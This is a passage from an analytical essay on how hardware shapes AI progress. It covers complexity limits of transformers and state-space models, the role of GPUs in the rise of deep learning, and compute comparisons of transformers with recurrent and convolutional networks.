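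The result depends little on the precision assumed. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved the same limit for values whose number of bits grows polynomially with n. Real chips use a fixed number of bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, report that fixed precision confines transformers to AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates.

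### Five objects and a list of swaps

Suppose five balls, A to E, lie in a row, and a text lists swaps. The task is to report the final order, however long the list is. For example, if the first swap exchanges places 1 and 3, ABCDE becomes CBADE. Exchanging places 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, and exchanging places 2 and 4 gives CDEBA.

A recurrent network can do this easily. Five balls have 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so the network needs to learn a table with 1,200 entries. Its state records the current order, and for each swap it looks up the resulting order. The work per swap stays constant, but a list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 steps in sequence.

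Many processors can do this faster by combining swaps. Two consecutive swaps combine into a single reordering, and so do two consecutive reorderings. One processor can combine swaps 1 and 2 while another combines swaps 3 and 4, which turns 1,000 swaps into 500 reorderings, then 250, and so on. This takes 10 rounds instead of 1,000 steps, but the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps. A model with a fixed number of layers therefore seems bound to have too few for a long enough list of swaps.

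"Seems" is necessary because nobody has proved that no constant-depth circuit can do the job. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains that, by a 1989 theorem, tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. This is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. The conclusion that transformers cannot track the balls therefore rests on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Most theorists believe it, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

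The problem needs at least five objects because the reorderings of four break down into a few simpler problems in which order is irrelevant, and a constant-depth circuit can solve those by counting. The reorderings of five objects do not break down this way. The same structure can appear in tracking chess moves, following who holds what in a story, or running a computer program, although Merrill and colleagues note that this depends on how the text describes the changes. Chess, for example, is hard in this sense if the text gives only each move's starting and final squares.

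### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate from the 2022 theorem that any model as parallelisable as the transformer will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. TC0 problems are roughly those that can be solved in constant time with enough processors, so a design that can process a text of any length in constant parallel time would fall into this class or one much like it. Since training very large models depends on parallelism, the tradeoff could be a weakness of scaling in general. They add that the limit might help learning by ruling out needlessly complicated solutions, though they have no evidence that it does.

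State-space models are a good test because they look like recurrent networks. They keep a state h of fixed size and update it by h(t) = A(t)·h(t−1) + B(t)·x(t). Unlike ordinary recurrent networks, they apply no function f after each update, so a program can compute the state at any position from products of the A matrices without computing every earlier state first.

Merrill and colleagues proved that the state adds no computational power in two well-known designs. In S4, an early state-space model, A is the same at every step, so the products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A changes with the input but is diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied by a single number of its own. Threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product in constant depth, so both designs are limited to TC0 and, if the conjecture is right, cannot track five objects. *The Computational Limits of State-Space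 Models and Mamba* (2024) gives the same result for Mamba with polynomial precision.

The team also trained small models to check the theory. They used three tasks, each with 60 possible states, so that only the rule for combining steps differed. The first was addition on a 60-hour clock, where order doesn't matter. The second used 60 of the reorderings of five objects. The third was in between, since order matters but a TC0 circuit exists. For each sequence length, the team looked for the fewest layers that gave over 90% accuracy. A recurrent network needed only one layer on all three tasks. The transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on both tasks where order matters, and the transformer needed at least as many as the other two.

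Complexity theory does not rule out a constant-depth solution to the in-between task. Either these designs cannot represent such a solution or training fails to find it. Models can therefore perform poorly at tracking for reasons the theorem does not cover.

A small change to the state-space model also shows that the tradeoff is less strict than its name suggests. If the input selects a full matrix A instead of a diagonal one, the matrices can represent swaps directly, because the product of full matrices depends on their order. Merrill and colleagues found that one layer of this model learned to track the objects. The model still trains in parallel by combining neighbouring matrices in pairs, as S4 and Mamba can, and this takes about 20 rounds for a million tokens. The main drawback in this case is the extra arithmetic. Multiplying two diagonal 16-by-16 matrices takes 16 multiplications,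 while multiplying two full ones by the usual method takes 4,096. When the paper appeared, nobody had shown that such a model would be practical for large-scale language modelling.

### How written steps restore serial computation

The 2022 theorem covers a transformer that reads a text and answers immediately. It does not cover one that first writes intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because each new token can then depend on the ones already written. To track the balls, such a transformer could write their new order after every swap. Each step would then require only the last order and the next swap, and the written text would serve the same purpose as the state in a recurrent network.

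*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer writing out intermediate steps can imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it uses attention to add up all the past moves and look back to the last time the machine was there, then reads what the machine wrote.

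The power gained depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n:

- If it grows like log n, the gain is small. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that the transformer remains in TC0.
- If it is proportional to n, the transformer can imitate any process with a fixed number of states, including the one with five balls.
- If it may grow like any power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

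These proofs use an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. They establish only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) went further in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proving that transformers can always solve more problems if they are allowed enough extra steps. For any reasonable number of steps r that is at least n, a transformer that may write r^1.01 steps can solve some problems that no transformer can solve with a constant multiple of r steps, and the same holds for any exponent above 1. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture, because it builds on a 1960s theorem that ordinary computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

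The table compares the designs on a list of n swaps. Its middle column counts the steps that have to happen in order during training.

| Design | Steps in order during training | Can track five objects at any length? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that answers at once | Constant | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| S4 or Mamba | About log n with the pairing method | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| State-space model with full, input-dependent matrices | About log n | Yes |
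| Recurrent network | n | Yes |
| Transformer that writes n steps | Constant, if the training text contains the steps | Yes |

The last row explains much of the appeal of written steps. If the training text already contains the steps, training stays parallel, and the model works serially only when someone uses it. That advantage disappears when the model has to write its own steps during training.

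### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use these results to argue that progress on many important problems, such as reasoning, decision-making and modelling systems that change over time, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They criticise reporting a model's computation as a single number, because this does not distinguish one long calculation from many short ones.

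Their definition of an inherently serial problem is stricter than the one behind the swaps example, because the problem must lie outside TC, a class that includes TC0 but lets the depth grow like a power of log n. By this definition, tracking five objects is a parallel problem, because the pairing method solves it in about log n rounds. A better example of a serial problem is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. As far as anyone knows, there is no general way to find a cell's value many steps later without computing the steps in between. Calling this problem serial also depends on a conjecture, that TC does not contain all of P.

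Liu and colleagues extend the claim to the motion of many colliding bodies, to sequential decisions and to mathematical questions. Their argument is weakest for mathematics. They observe that the solution to a school problem is a network of dependent calculations, and that evaluating such networks is, in general, inherently serial. But most school problems need only a few steps, so we can learn little about them from the general case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or give answers that are close enough.

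Their experimental evidence comes from other groups' data. On four mathematics benchmarks, one longer chain of reasoning gave better results than a majority vote over several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In a simulated walking task, a network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096. These comparisons support using computation for longer sequences of steps, but they can't establish that the tasks lie outside TC.

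They also prove that taking many steps does not always let a model solve problems outside TC0. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many rounds, which looks serial. But if its network is limited to TC0 and its answer has a fixed size, the whole model can solve only TC0 problems, even with unlimited rounds. The proof assumes that training has worked well, because it relies on the model getting close to the right distribution after relatively few rounds.

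### Could a forecaster have used this?

In 2022, someone who believed that hardware selects parallel methods could have used the parallelism tradeoff to predict that the transformer's likely successors would share its limit, because they would also train in parallel. Progress on some problems would therefore need another source of serial steps. This forecast would have been useful because it would have given people reason to doubt that S4 or similar models would remove the limit, and to pay more attention to written steps. Developers later used written steps in reasoning models, which they train to write long chains of steps before answering.

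But the experiments came before the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments from 2021 and 2022 in which writing out steps had already improved transformers' reasoning, and in their own paper they set out to explain why. Their 2022 paper mentions that the proof doesn't cover a model that uses its own earlier output, but they present this as a limitation of the analysis, not as a prediction that written steps would help.

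The theorems also leave several remedies open. A developer could repeat the same layers many times, return to recurrent networks, use full matrices in a state-space model, or have the model write out intermediate steps. Hardware fit helps to choose between them, since written steps need no new kernels and can leave training parallel, while a recurrent network gives up parallel training. The theorems and hardware fit are more useful together here than either is alone, though this is easier to see now than it would have been in 2022. Neither would have been enough to predict that models would learn to write useful steps.

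A more basic objection is that the theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, while every real model has a maximum. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. If each token were a swap, the pairing method would take 18 rounds, so a transformer that completed one round per layer could handle its longest possible list with 18 layers without contradicting the theorems. The experiments with small models suggest that training may not find this solution, but that is a different obstacle. Adding a few more layers would help much less with Rule 110, where the known methods need many more rounds as the number of rows grows.

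A provable weakness may also matter little in practice. Recurrent networks could track five objects long before transformers existed, but the transformer displaced them anyway. Its other advantages evidently outweighed this weakness on the tasks developers cared about. A forecaster would need to know when the weakness would start to hold back progress, and the theorems can't be used to predict that because they apply equally to the first transformers in 2017 and to later ones.

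A need for serial computation also doesn't imply that new kinds of chip will come next. Liu and colleagues advise hardware designers to invest in fast sequential processors that move less data, such as Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. But GPUs can already generate long chains of tokens fairly cheaply when they serve many users at once, though each user still has to wait. At 10 milliseconds per token, the figure in the JAX textbook's exercise, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds. Demand for different chips will therefore depend on how much users will pay for a faster answer.

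## Case history: neural networks before and after graphics processors

People who believe that hardware determines which methods succeed usually cite the rise of deep learning as proof. Researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation by 1989, but deep networks became the dominant method in image recognition only after 2012. Hooker blames the delay mostly on CPUs.

Neural networks did succeed at some tasks on CPUs, including recognizing small images. The standard test of the time was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In 2003 a convolutional network set the record on it, with an error rate of 0.40%. Still, more researchers were working on support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, than on neural networks. Since CPUs were enough for small images, we have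 to look at larger networks and images to see what graphics processors contributed.

### The first networks on graphics chips

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a graphics card to run a neural network that detected text in images. The network processed one small window of pixels at a time, which meant multiplying a matrix by a vector. They grouped many windows into a single matrix product, and the card ran about 20 times faster than a CPU. Preparing the data took almost 90% of the card's time, and the multiplication took about 6%. They had already trained the network, so the speedup applied only to running it.

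Training gained much less at first. In 2005 Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a two-layer network on MNIST for *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*. They had to express every step as instructions for colouring the pixels of a triangle. Their NVIDIA card trained the largest network 3.3 times as fast as their own CPU code, but Intel's tuned mathematics library made the same CPU 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the card's advantage to 1.5 times. On the smallest network, the CPU with Intel's library was faster than the card. A card from ATI reached a speed-up of 7, but its 24-bit arithmetic lost the tiny changes that training makes to the weights, and the error rate doubled.

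Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, found a way to turn a convolutional layer into one matrix product by copying overlapping patches of the image into the rows of a matrix. With a tuned library, this made training on a CPU 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, while their GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original CPU code. A researcher in 2006 who already had good CPU software could therefore expect a GPU to cut training time by about a quarter. According to a summary by the programming site OpenGenus, the networks' test error was below 1.2%, which was not close to the MNIST record.

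### From threefold to seventyfold

In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, a programming language similar to C that let programmers use graphics cards without expressing their calculations as graphics operations. The cards were also improving quickly. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng compared a GTX 280 gaming card with a dual-core CPU running a tuned library. They trained one layer at a time on unlabelled images, a common way to prepare a deep network. For a layer with 45 million weights, a million examples took 29 minutes on the card and nearly 35 hours on the CPU. The card was 72.6 times faster for that layer, but only 12.9 times faster for the smallest one.

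Networks in which each unit sees one patch of the image ran only about 10 times faster on graphics processors, as the roofline rule predicts, because their work breaks up into many small matrix products. Raina and colleagues measured only running times, so their results don't show that the larger networks were more accurate.

The alternative to GPUs, a machine or cluster with many CPU cores, suited other methods better. Logistic regression and simple support vector machines can be trained by dividing the examples among the cores and combining the results at the end. Deep networks adjust their weights after every small batch, and each adjustment depends on the one before, so they needed a chip that could split up the work within a single batch.

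The clearest test of the hardware explanation came a year later. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) deliberately used old methods: fully connected networks, plain backpropagation, random starting weights and tanh, the S-shaped function that networks had used for decades. They created extra training data by slightly deforming the digits, as other researchers had done in 2003. The new element was a GTX 280 graphics processor, which ran the training calculations 40 times as fast as a CPU. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and after 114.5 hours of training it got 0.35% of the test digits wrong. At one-fortieth of the speed, training would have taken about six months.

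The best earlier result was 0.39%, so the new record meant only four fewer misread digits in 10,000. A more informative comparison is with a fully connected network from 2003, which had one hidden layer of 800 units and an error rate of 0.70%. Using a larger network and training it much longer halved the old method's error rate and brought it level with far more elaborate methods. The following year, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported an error rate of 0.31% from combining several such networks.

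Also in 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues moved on to convolutional networks and harder images in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They used NORB, a set of stereo images of three-dimensional objects, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On a GPU, small networks trained just over 10 times as fast as on a CPU, and the largest trained more than 60 times as fast.

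| Work | What the GPU did | Speed-up over a CPU | Error rate | Best earlier error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Ran a trained text detector | 20 | Not reported | – |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | Trained a two-layer network | Up to 3.3 | Same as on the CPU | – |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Trained convolutional networks | 3.1 to 4.1 | Under 1.2% | 0.40% (MNIST) |
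| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Trained single layers on unlabelled images | 12.9 to 72.6 | Not reported | – |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | Trained deep, fully connected networks | 40 | 0.35% (MNIST) | 0.39% |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | Trained deep convolutional networks | 10 to 60 | 2.53% (NORB), 19.51% (CIFAR-10) | 2.87%, 20.40% |

The speed-ups are not strictly comparable, because each team chose its own CPU and tuned its code to a different degree. The error rates show that GPU training had not produced a decisive lead by 2011. A network trained on GPUs had already set the earlier record on NORB, and a much shallower method had set the earlier record on CIFAR-10.

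### AlexNet

The decisive result came in 2012, in a competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants had about 1.2 million photographs to train on and had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network now called AlexNet. Its five guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

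AlexNet had about 60 million weights, and its designers trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too large for one card, so they put half on each. The work suited the cards very well because most of it was matrix multiplication. *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (Warden, 2015) reproduces measurements of a network with AlexNet's design. The layers that run as matrix products took 95% of the time on a GPU and 89% on a CPU.

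In 2010 and 2011, Cireşan's group reduced the best earlier error rates by 4 to 12%. In 2012, AlexNet's error rate was more than 40% below the runner-up's. Cireşan's group achieved a similar reduction that year in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), from 5.00 to 2.70% on a version of NORB with cluttered backgrounds. Large networks seem to have had a bigger advantage on harder images, where small ones were least adequate.

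### Google's cluster and Stanford's GPUs

In 2012 it was also possible to train a large network on CPUs. That summer a team at Google trained one with about a billion weights on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, using 16,000 CPU cores across 1,000 machines for three days. The network learned to detect cats, among other things. A blog post from the time, Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, attributes the network's advance over earlier results simply to more computation.

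*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this approach, which it calls scaling out, with scaling up with GPUs. Coates and colleagues trained a network of about the same size in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Hooker gives the hardware as two CPU cores and four GPUs, and *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) repeats her figures. The figure of four GPUs covers only one of the three machines, so the correct comparison is between 16,000 cores and 12 GPUs.

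That works out at over 1,300 cores for each GPU, but a GPU was not 1,300 times as fast as a core. The largest speed-up that Raina and colleagues measured for a card over a single core was about 130 times. Coates's group had newer cards, which explains part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from communication, since 1,000 machines on an ordinary network spend much more time waiting for each other than three machines with fast links. The comparison is more informative about who could afford to train such a network. A university group could buy three machines, while very few organisations had 16,000 cores to spare.

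### Better data and better techniques

Several things besides hardware changed between 1989 and 2012, and any of them might have been the real cause of neural networks' success. ImageNet is the strongest candidate, because a network with 60 million weights would memorise a small set of pictures, and labelling the photographs by hand did not require fast chips. But the runner-up in 2012 had the same photographs, so the data can explain AlexNet's lead only if networks were better able to use them. Training a network on that many photographs also took a great deal of computation. The data and the chips each made the other more valuable, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

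A second candidate is the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero and otherwise leaves its input unchanged. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a network with these units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with tanh. Inventing them required no special chip, and they would have helped on a CPU too. The earlier results did not depend on them, since Cireşan's group used tanh in 2010 and 2011.

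The case for better starting weights is weaker, because deep networks succeeded without them. The error signal tends to fade as backpropagation carries it from layer to layer, and many researchers believed that deep networks needed careful preparation, such as training each layer separately beforehand. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed choosing the range of the starting weights according to each layer's size. But Cireşan's group got good results by drawing all starting weights at random from one fixed range, and AlexNet's designers did much the same. The older method worked given enough training, but researchers hadn't known this because a fair trial would have taken weeks or months on a CPU.

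Dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step, so the network can't rely on any particular combination of them. Without it, AlexNet memorised too much of its training data. Dropout also roughly doubled the number of training steps required, so it suited people with computation to spare.

Researchers often needed a fast chip to find out whether a technique worked, even when the technique itself did not need one. Cireşan and colleagues describe convolutional networks as having many building blocks that designers set by trial and error, with speed as the limiting factor. Their best result on NORB is an average over 100 training runs. Each run took about five passes through the data, and each pass took 35 minutes on a GPU or more than 35 hours on a CPU. All 100 runs would therefore take about 12 days on one GPU or two years on one CPU. On CIFAR-10, shifting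 the training images by up to 5% reduced the error from 28.87% to 20.26%, while tripling the width of the network's convolutional layers reduced it by less than one further percentage point. Shifting the images took little computation, but the GPU let the researchers test it, along with several alternatives that did not help, in a reasonable time.

### How long researchers would have waited

Suppose nobody had built GPUs. Researchers would then have had to wait until CPUs caught up. If a GPU is S times as fast as a CPU, and CPUs double in speed every T years, the delay is

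delay = T × log₂(S)

A tenfold gain equals 3.3 doublings, and a fiftyfold gain equals 5.6. At one doubling every two years, gains of that size take about 7 to 11 years. Without graphics processors, results that came in 2012 would therefore have come between 2019 and 2023.

Both inputs are uncertain. Cireşan and colleagues say that CPU cores were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried networks on MNIST, in about 1998. Twentyfold growth in 12 years is a doubling every 2.8 years. By 2009, Raina and colleagues noted that power limits were holding back clock speeds and that most further growth came from adding cores, so the speed of a single core may plausibly have doubled only every four years. But Cireşan's group estimated that computing power per euro grew 100 to 1,000 times per decade, and even the lower figure means a doubling every 1.5 years.

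Clusters shorten the wait. If a cluster does the work of C CPUs, S in the formula becomes S/C. The table shows the delay with one CPU and with a cluster that does the work of eight.

| CPU speed doubles every | GPU gain of 10, one CPU | GPU gain of 50, one CPU | GPU gain of 10, cluster | GPU gain of 50, cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 5 years | 8 years | 0.5 years | 4 years |
| 2 years | 7 years | 11 years | 0.6 years | 5 years |
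| 2.8 years | 9 years | 16 years | 0.9 years | 7 years |
| 4 years | 13 years | 23 years | 1.3 years | 11 years |

Google, with its 16,000 cores, would not have had to wait. Better software would also have shortened the wait. The early GPU papers show that tuning alone could make a CPU two to three times as fast. If the CPU code used to measure a fiftyfold GPU speedup could have run 2.5 times as fast, the wait would be 2.6 years shorter at the two-year doubling rate. At the same rate, a sixfold gain from rectified linear units saves about five years, as much as some estimates for the GPUs.

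The formula holds training time fixed. A group willing to wait longer could have trained AlexNet on two CPUs in two months if GPUs were ten times faster, or nine months if they were fifty times faster. But that group would have needed to know the right design already, and AlexNet's designers found it by training many networks. A field that can try one design every nine months takes far longer to find a good one, and few people would have funded such long runs before anyone had shown that large networks were worth it. A delay of several years seems a safe conclusion for most laboratories, though the table doesn't show whether it would have been five years or fifteen.

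### Timing and the eventual winner

There is strong evidence that hardware fit affected when neural networks succeeded. The algorithms already existed, but running them at a useful size took months on a CPU, and they succeeded within a few years of CUDA's release. Cireşan's 2010 experiment comes close to isolating hardware as the cause, because nearly everything in it except the chip was old, but it tested only digit recognition. Hardware's effect is harder to isolate for photographs, because the chips, the data and several techniques arrived together.

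It is much harder to argue that GPUs made the wrong method win, because some rival would have to have been better value on other hardware. The best evidence for this is a remark by Steinkraus and colleagues, who considered support vector machines, decision trees and several other methods before choosing neural networks for their GPU. They ruled out the other methods because they needed too much access to memory. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, likewise believe that decision trees would be far more common today without massively parallel chips.

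But rival methods soon ran on GPUs too. Raina and colleagues cite a GPU version of support vector machines from 2008, four years before AlexNet. Seet and colleagues also give a reason why trees would have lost on images anyway. Each branch of an ordinary decision tree tests a single input, such as one pixel, which is a poor way to recognise an object that can appear anywhere in a picture. They report that the best tree methods generally still beat deep networks on tables of data, where each column has its own meaning. This suggests the type of problem mattered a great deal, since GPUs were available for both. Convolutional networks had already held the MNIST record in 2003, without GPUs.

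Without GPUs, then, deep networks would most likely have won later. But nobody can rule out that, in an extra decade, researchers would have improved some other method so much that networks never caught up. Arthur's model shows that a single victory is weak evidence of how large the winner's advantage was, and the rise of deep learning happened only once.

The hardware trend was already visible in 2005, when Steinkraus and colleagues observed that GPUs were improving faster than CPUs and predicted that the speed-up from using GPUs would grow with each new generation of cards. They credited the mass market for graphics, which had brought the price of a high-end card down to between $200 and $500, whereas special machines for machine learning had usually failed. Chip makers were designing those cards for video games, so their plans could be used to predict how fast the chips would become, but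 not that neural networks would be the method to benefit. Steinkraus and colleagues could see the connection because they had been training networks to read handwriting, and a single run could take more than three weeks.

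## Controlled comparisons: transformers against recurrent networks

Transformers displaced recurrent networks in machine translation and language modelling after 2017. They may have won because they learn more from each arithmetic operation, or because they can perform more operations per second on the same chip. Researchers can compare learning per operation by training both kinds of network on the same text and counting the operations each one uses. The distinction matters for forecasting because better kernels or a new kind of chip could erase a lead in operations per second, but not a lead in learning per operation.

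### Training progress per day

The two explanations correspond to two factors in one product:

training progress per day = peak speed × utilisation × progress per operation

Peak speed here means operations per day. Progress per operation is easiest to measure by comparing methods. If one method reaches a given accuracy with half as many operations as another, it makes twice as much progress per operation.

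Suppose, hypothetically, that a recurrent design learns 1.3 times as much per operation as a transformer but uses only 10% of the chip's peak speed, while the transformer uses 40%. Their relative learning speeds on that chip are 1.3 × 0.10 = 0.13 and 1 × 0.40 = 0.40, so the transformer learns about three times as fast. If a programmer then rewrites the recurrent design's kernels and raises its utilisation to 35%, its speed rises to 0.455, which is 14% faster than the transformer. It needs about 31% utilisation to match the transformer. Someone who saw only the first comparison would have wrongly concluded that the recurrent design learns less per operation.

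Progress per operation falls as training goes on, and it falls faster for some methods than for others. A ratio such as 1.3 therefore applies only at a particular accuracy or amount of computation.

### Translation before the transformer

Most of the recurrent networks compared with transformers were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from 1997. An LSTM has gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state it keeps and how much new information it adds. Because the gates depend on the previous state, an LSTM also has to process its input in order.

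This was already a practical problem in 2014. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* describes an LSTM translation model that processed about 1,700 words per second on one GPU, which its developers considered too slow. They gave each of its four layers a separate GPU and used four more for the large matrix that turns the network's state into word probabilities. The eight GPUs processed 6,300 words per second, only 3.7 times as many as one, and training took about ten days.

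*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a similar difficulty with an LSTM system whose layers were also spread over several GPUs. The bottom layer processed each sentence both forwards and backwards, so the layers above it had to wait until both passes were complete.

Convolutional networks avoided this because each layer operates on fixed-size windows of words, which a GPU can process all at once. Gehring, Auli and Grangier (2016), in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation*, used one for the part of the system that processes the source sentence. The system was almost as accurate as a very deep LSTM at translating English to French.

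*Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and Grangier, May 2017) described a translation model that was entirely convolutional. The model beat Google's LSTM system on English-to-German translation by about half a point of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones. It also ran about ten times as fast. The transformer appeared the following month.

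### What the 2017 transformer paper measured

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues justified building a model from attention alone by comparing the number of operations in a layer, the number of steps that must happen in order, and the longest path that information travels between two words. Short paths make it easier to learn how distant words are related. In the table, n is the number of words in a sentence, d is the number of values that represent each word, and k is the width of a convolutional window.

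| Layer | Operations | Steps in order | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | n² × d | Constant | Constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | Constant | Logarithm of n, if the windows skip words |

For short texts, attention and recurrent layers need broadly similar amounts of arithmetic, although the first column shows far less for attention. With 50 words and 512 values per word, it gives about 1.3 million operations for attention and about 13 million for a recurrent layer. But the attention figure leaves out the matrix products that compute the queries, keys and values, which at this length take far more operations than the comparisons themselves. The two kinds of layer differ clearly in the other two columns, but of those only the number of steps in order concerns hardware fit.

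Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on eight P100s, NVIDIA GPUs of the time. The base model had 65 million weights and took 12 hours to train, while the big model had 213 million and took three and a half days. They compared both with other teams' published results. The mixture-of-experts model in the table is a recurrent system that uses only some of its weights for each word.

| Model | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Stated cost, English–German (10¹⁸ operations) | Stated cost, English–French (10¹⁸ operations) |
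|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
| Convolutional model | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 20 | 120 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The base transformer beat every rival at English-to-German translation, using about a seventh of the stated training compute of Google's system. It came last at English-to-French translation, where the training set was eight times as large, though it used about a fortieth of the others' compute. The big transformer won there too, with at most a fifth of the mixture-of-experts model's compute.

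Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of training operations by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed for each type of GPU, which was 9.5 trillion operations per second for the P100. For the base model, 12 hours on eight GPUs at that speed comes to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A model that leaves half of the chip idle takes twice as long to train, so its estimate doubles. The table therefore adjusts for the speed of each team's chips but does not separate progress per operation from utilisation.

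Training a transformer takes about six operations per weight for each pair of source and target tokens. The base model was trained on 100,000 batches of about 25,000 pairs, which comes to about 10¹⁸ operations, or 30% of the stated figure. The same calculation gives 42% for the big model. The table doesn't contain enough information to repeat this for the rival models, so we can't use it to work out how much of the transformer's lead comes from each of the two factors.

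Some of the lead may also have come from how the team trained the model. Removing dropout lowered the base transformer's score on the development sentences by 1.2 BLEU points, and removing label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of the right word, lowered it by half a point. Nobody retrained the rival models with the same techniques for the comparison.

### Convolutional networks were parallel and still lost

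Convolutional models are the best evidence that hardware fit alone did not pick the winner. Like transformers, they need a constant number of steps per layer, however long the sentence is. Yet Gehring's convolutional model had a higher reported training compute and a lower score than the big transformer from English to French and the base transformer from English to German.

The likely reason is the number of layers information must pass through to connect distant words. If each layer combines a word with the four before it, information needs 25 layers to travel 100 words, whereas attention connects any two words in a single layer. But the designs also had different training recipes, and equal numbers of sequential steps don't guarantee equal use of the hardware.

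*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) provides a cleaner test. The team trained ten designs, including a lighter convolutional one from 2019, on C4, a large collection of web text. The models had between 15 million and 40 billion weights, and each used the same optimiser, the same number of training steps and 16 TPUs. They reported the operations in each step and the number of steps per second, so a reader can calculate how fast each model did arithmetic.

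| Model | Operations per pass (relative units) | Steps per second | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, large | 34.3 | 3.6 | 123 | 1.61 |
| Convolutional, large | 41.0 | 3.0 | 123 | 1.76 |
| Transformer, XL | 63.8 | 1.3 | 83 | 1.49 |
| Convolutional, XL | 77.0 | 1.0 | 77 | 1.75 |

The loss measures how badly a model predicts missing or following text, so lower is better. The two designs performed the same amount of arithmetic on the chips at the large size and differed by only 7% at the XL size, so their utilisation was about equal. But the convolutional model learned less. Nearly doubling its computation lowered its loss by 0.01, while a similar increase lowered the transformer's by 0.12.

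The Performer did worse still. It approximates attention so that the computation grows in proportion to a text's length instead of the square of its length. At the base size, it completed 26% more steps per second than the transformer. But the large Performer had a higher loss than the small transformer, which used about a ninth of the computation.

A lead in small trials could also disappear at larger sizes. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, scored slightly better than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47, where lower is better). At the XL size it scored worse (1.55 against 1.49), despite using 12% more computation per pass.

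All ten models used a training recipe that came from earlier work on transformers, which may have put the non-transformer models at a disadvantage. The study also included no LSTM. It shows that parallel designs can differ greatly in progress per operation, but it can't establish whether transformers are better than recurrent networks.

### LSTMs at equal size and equal computation

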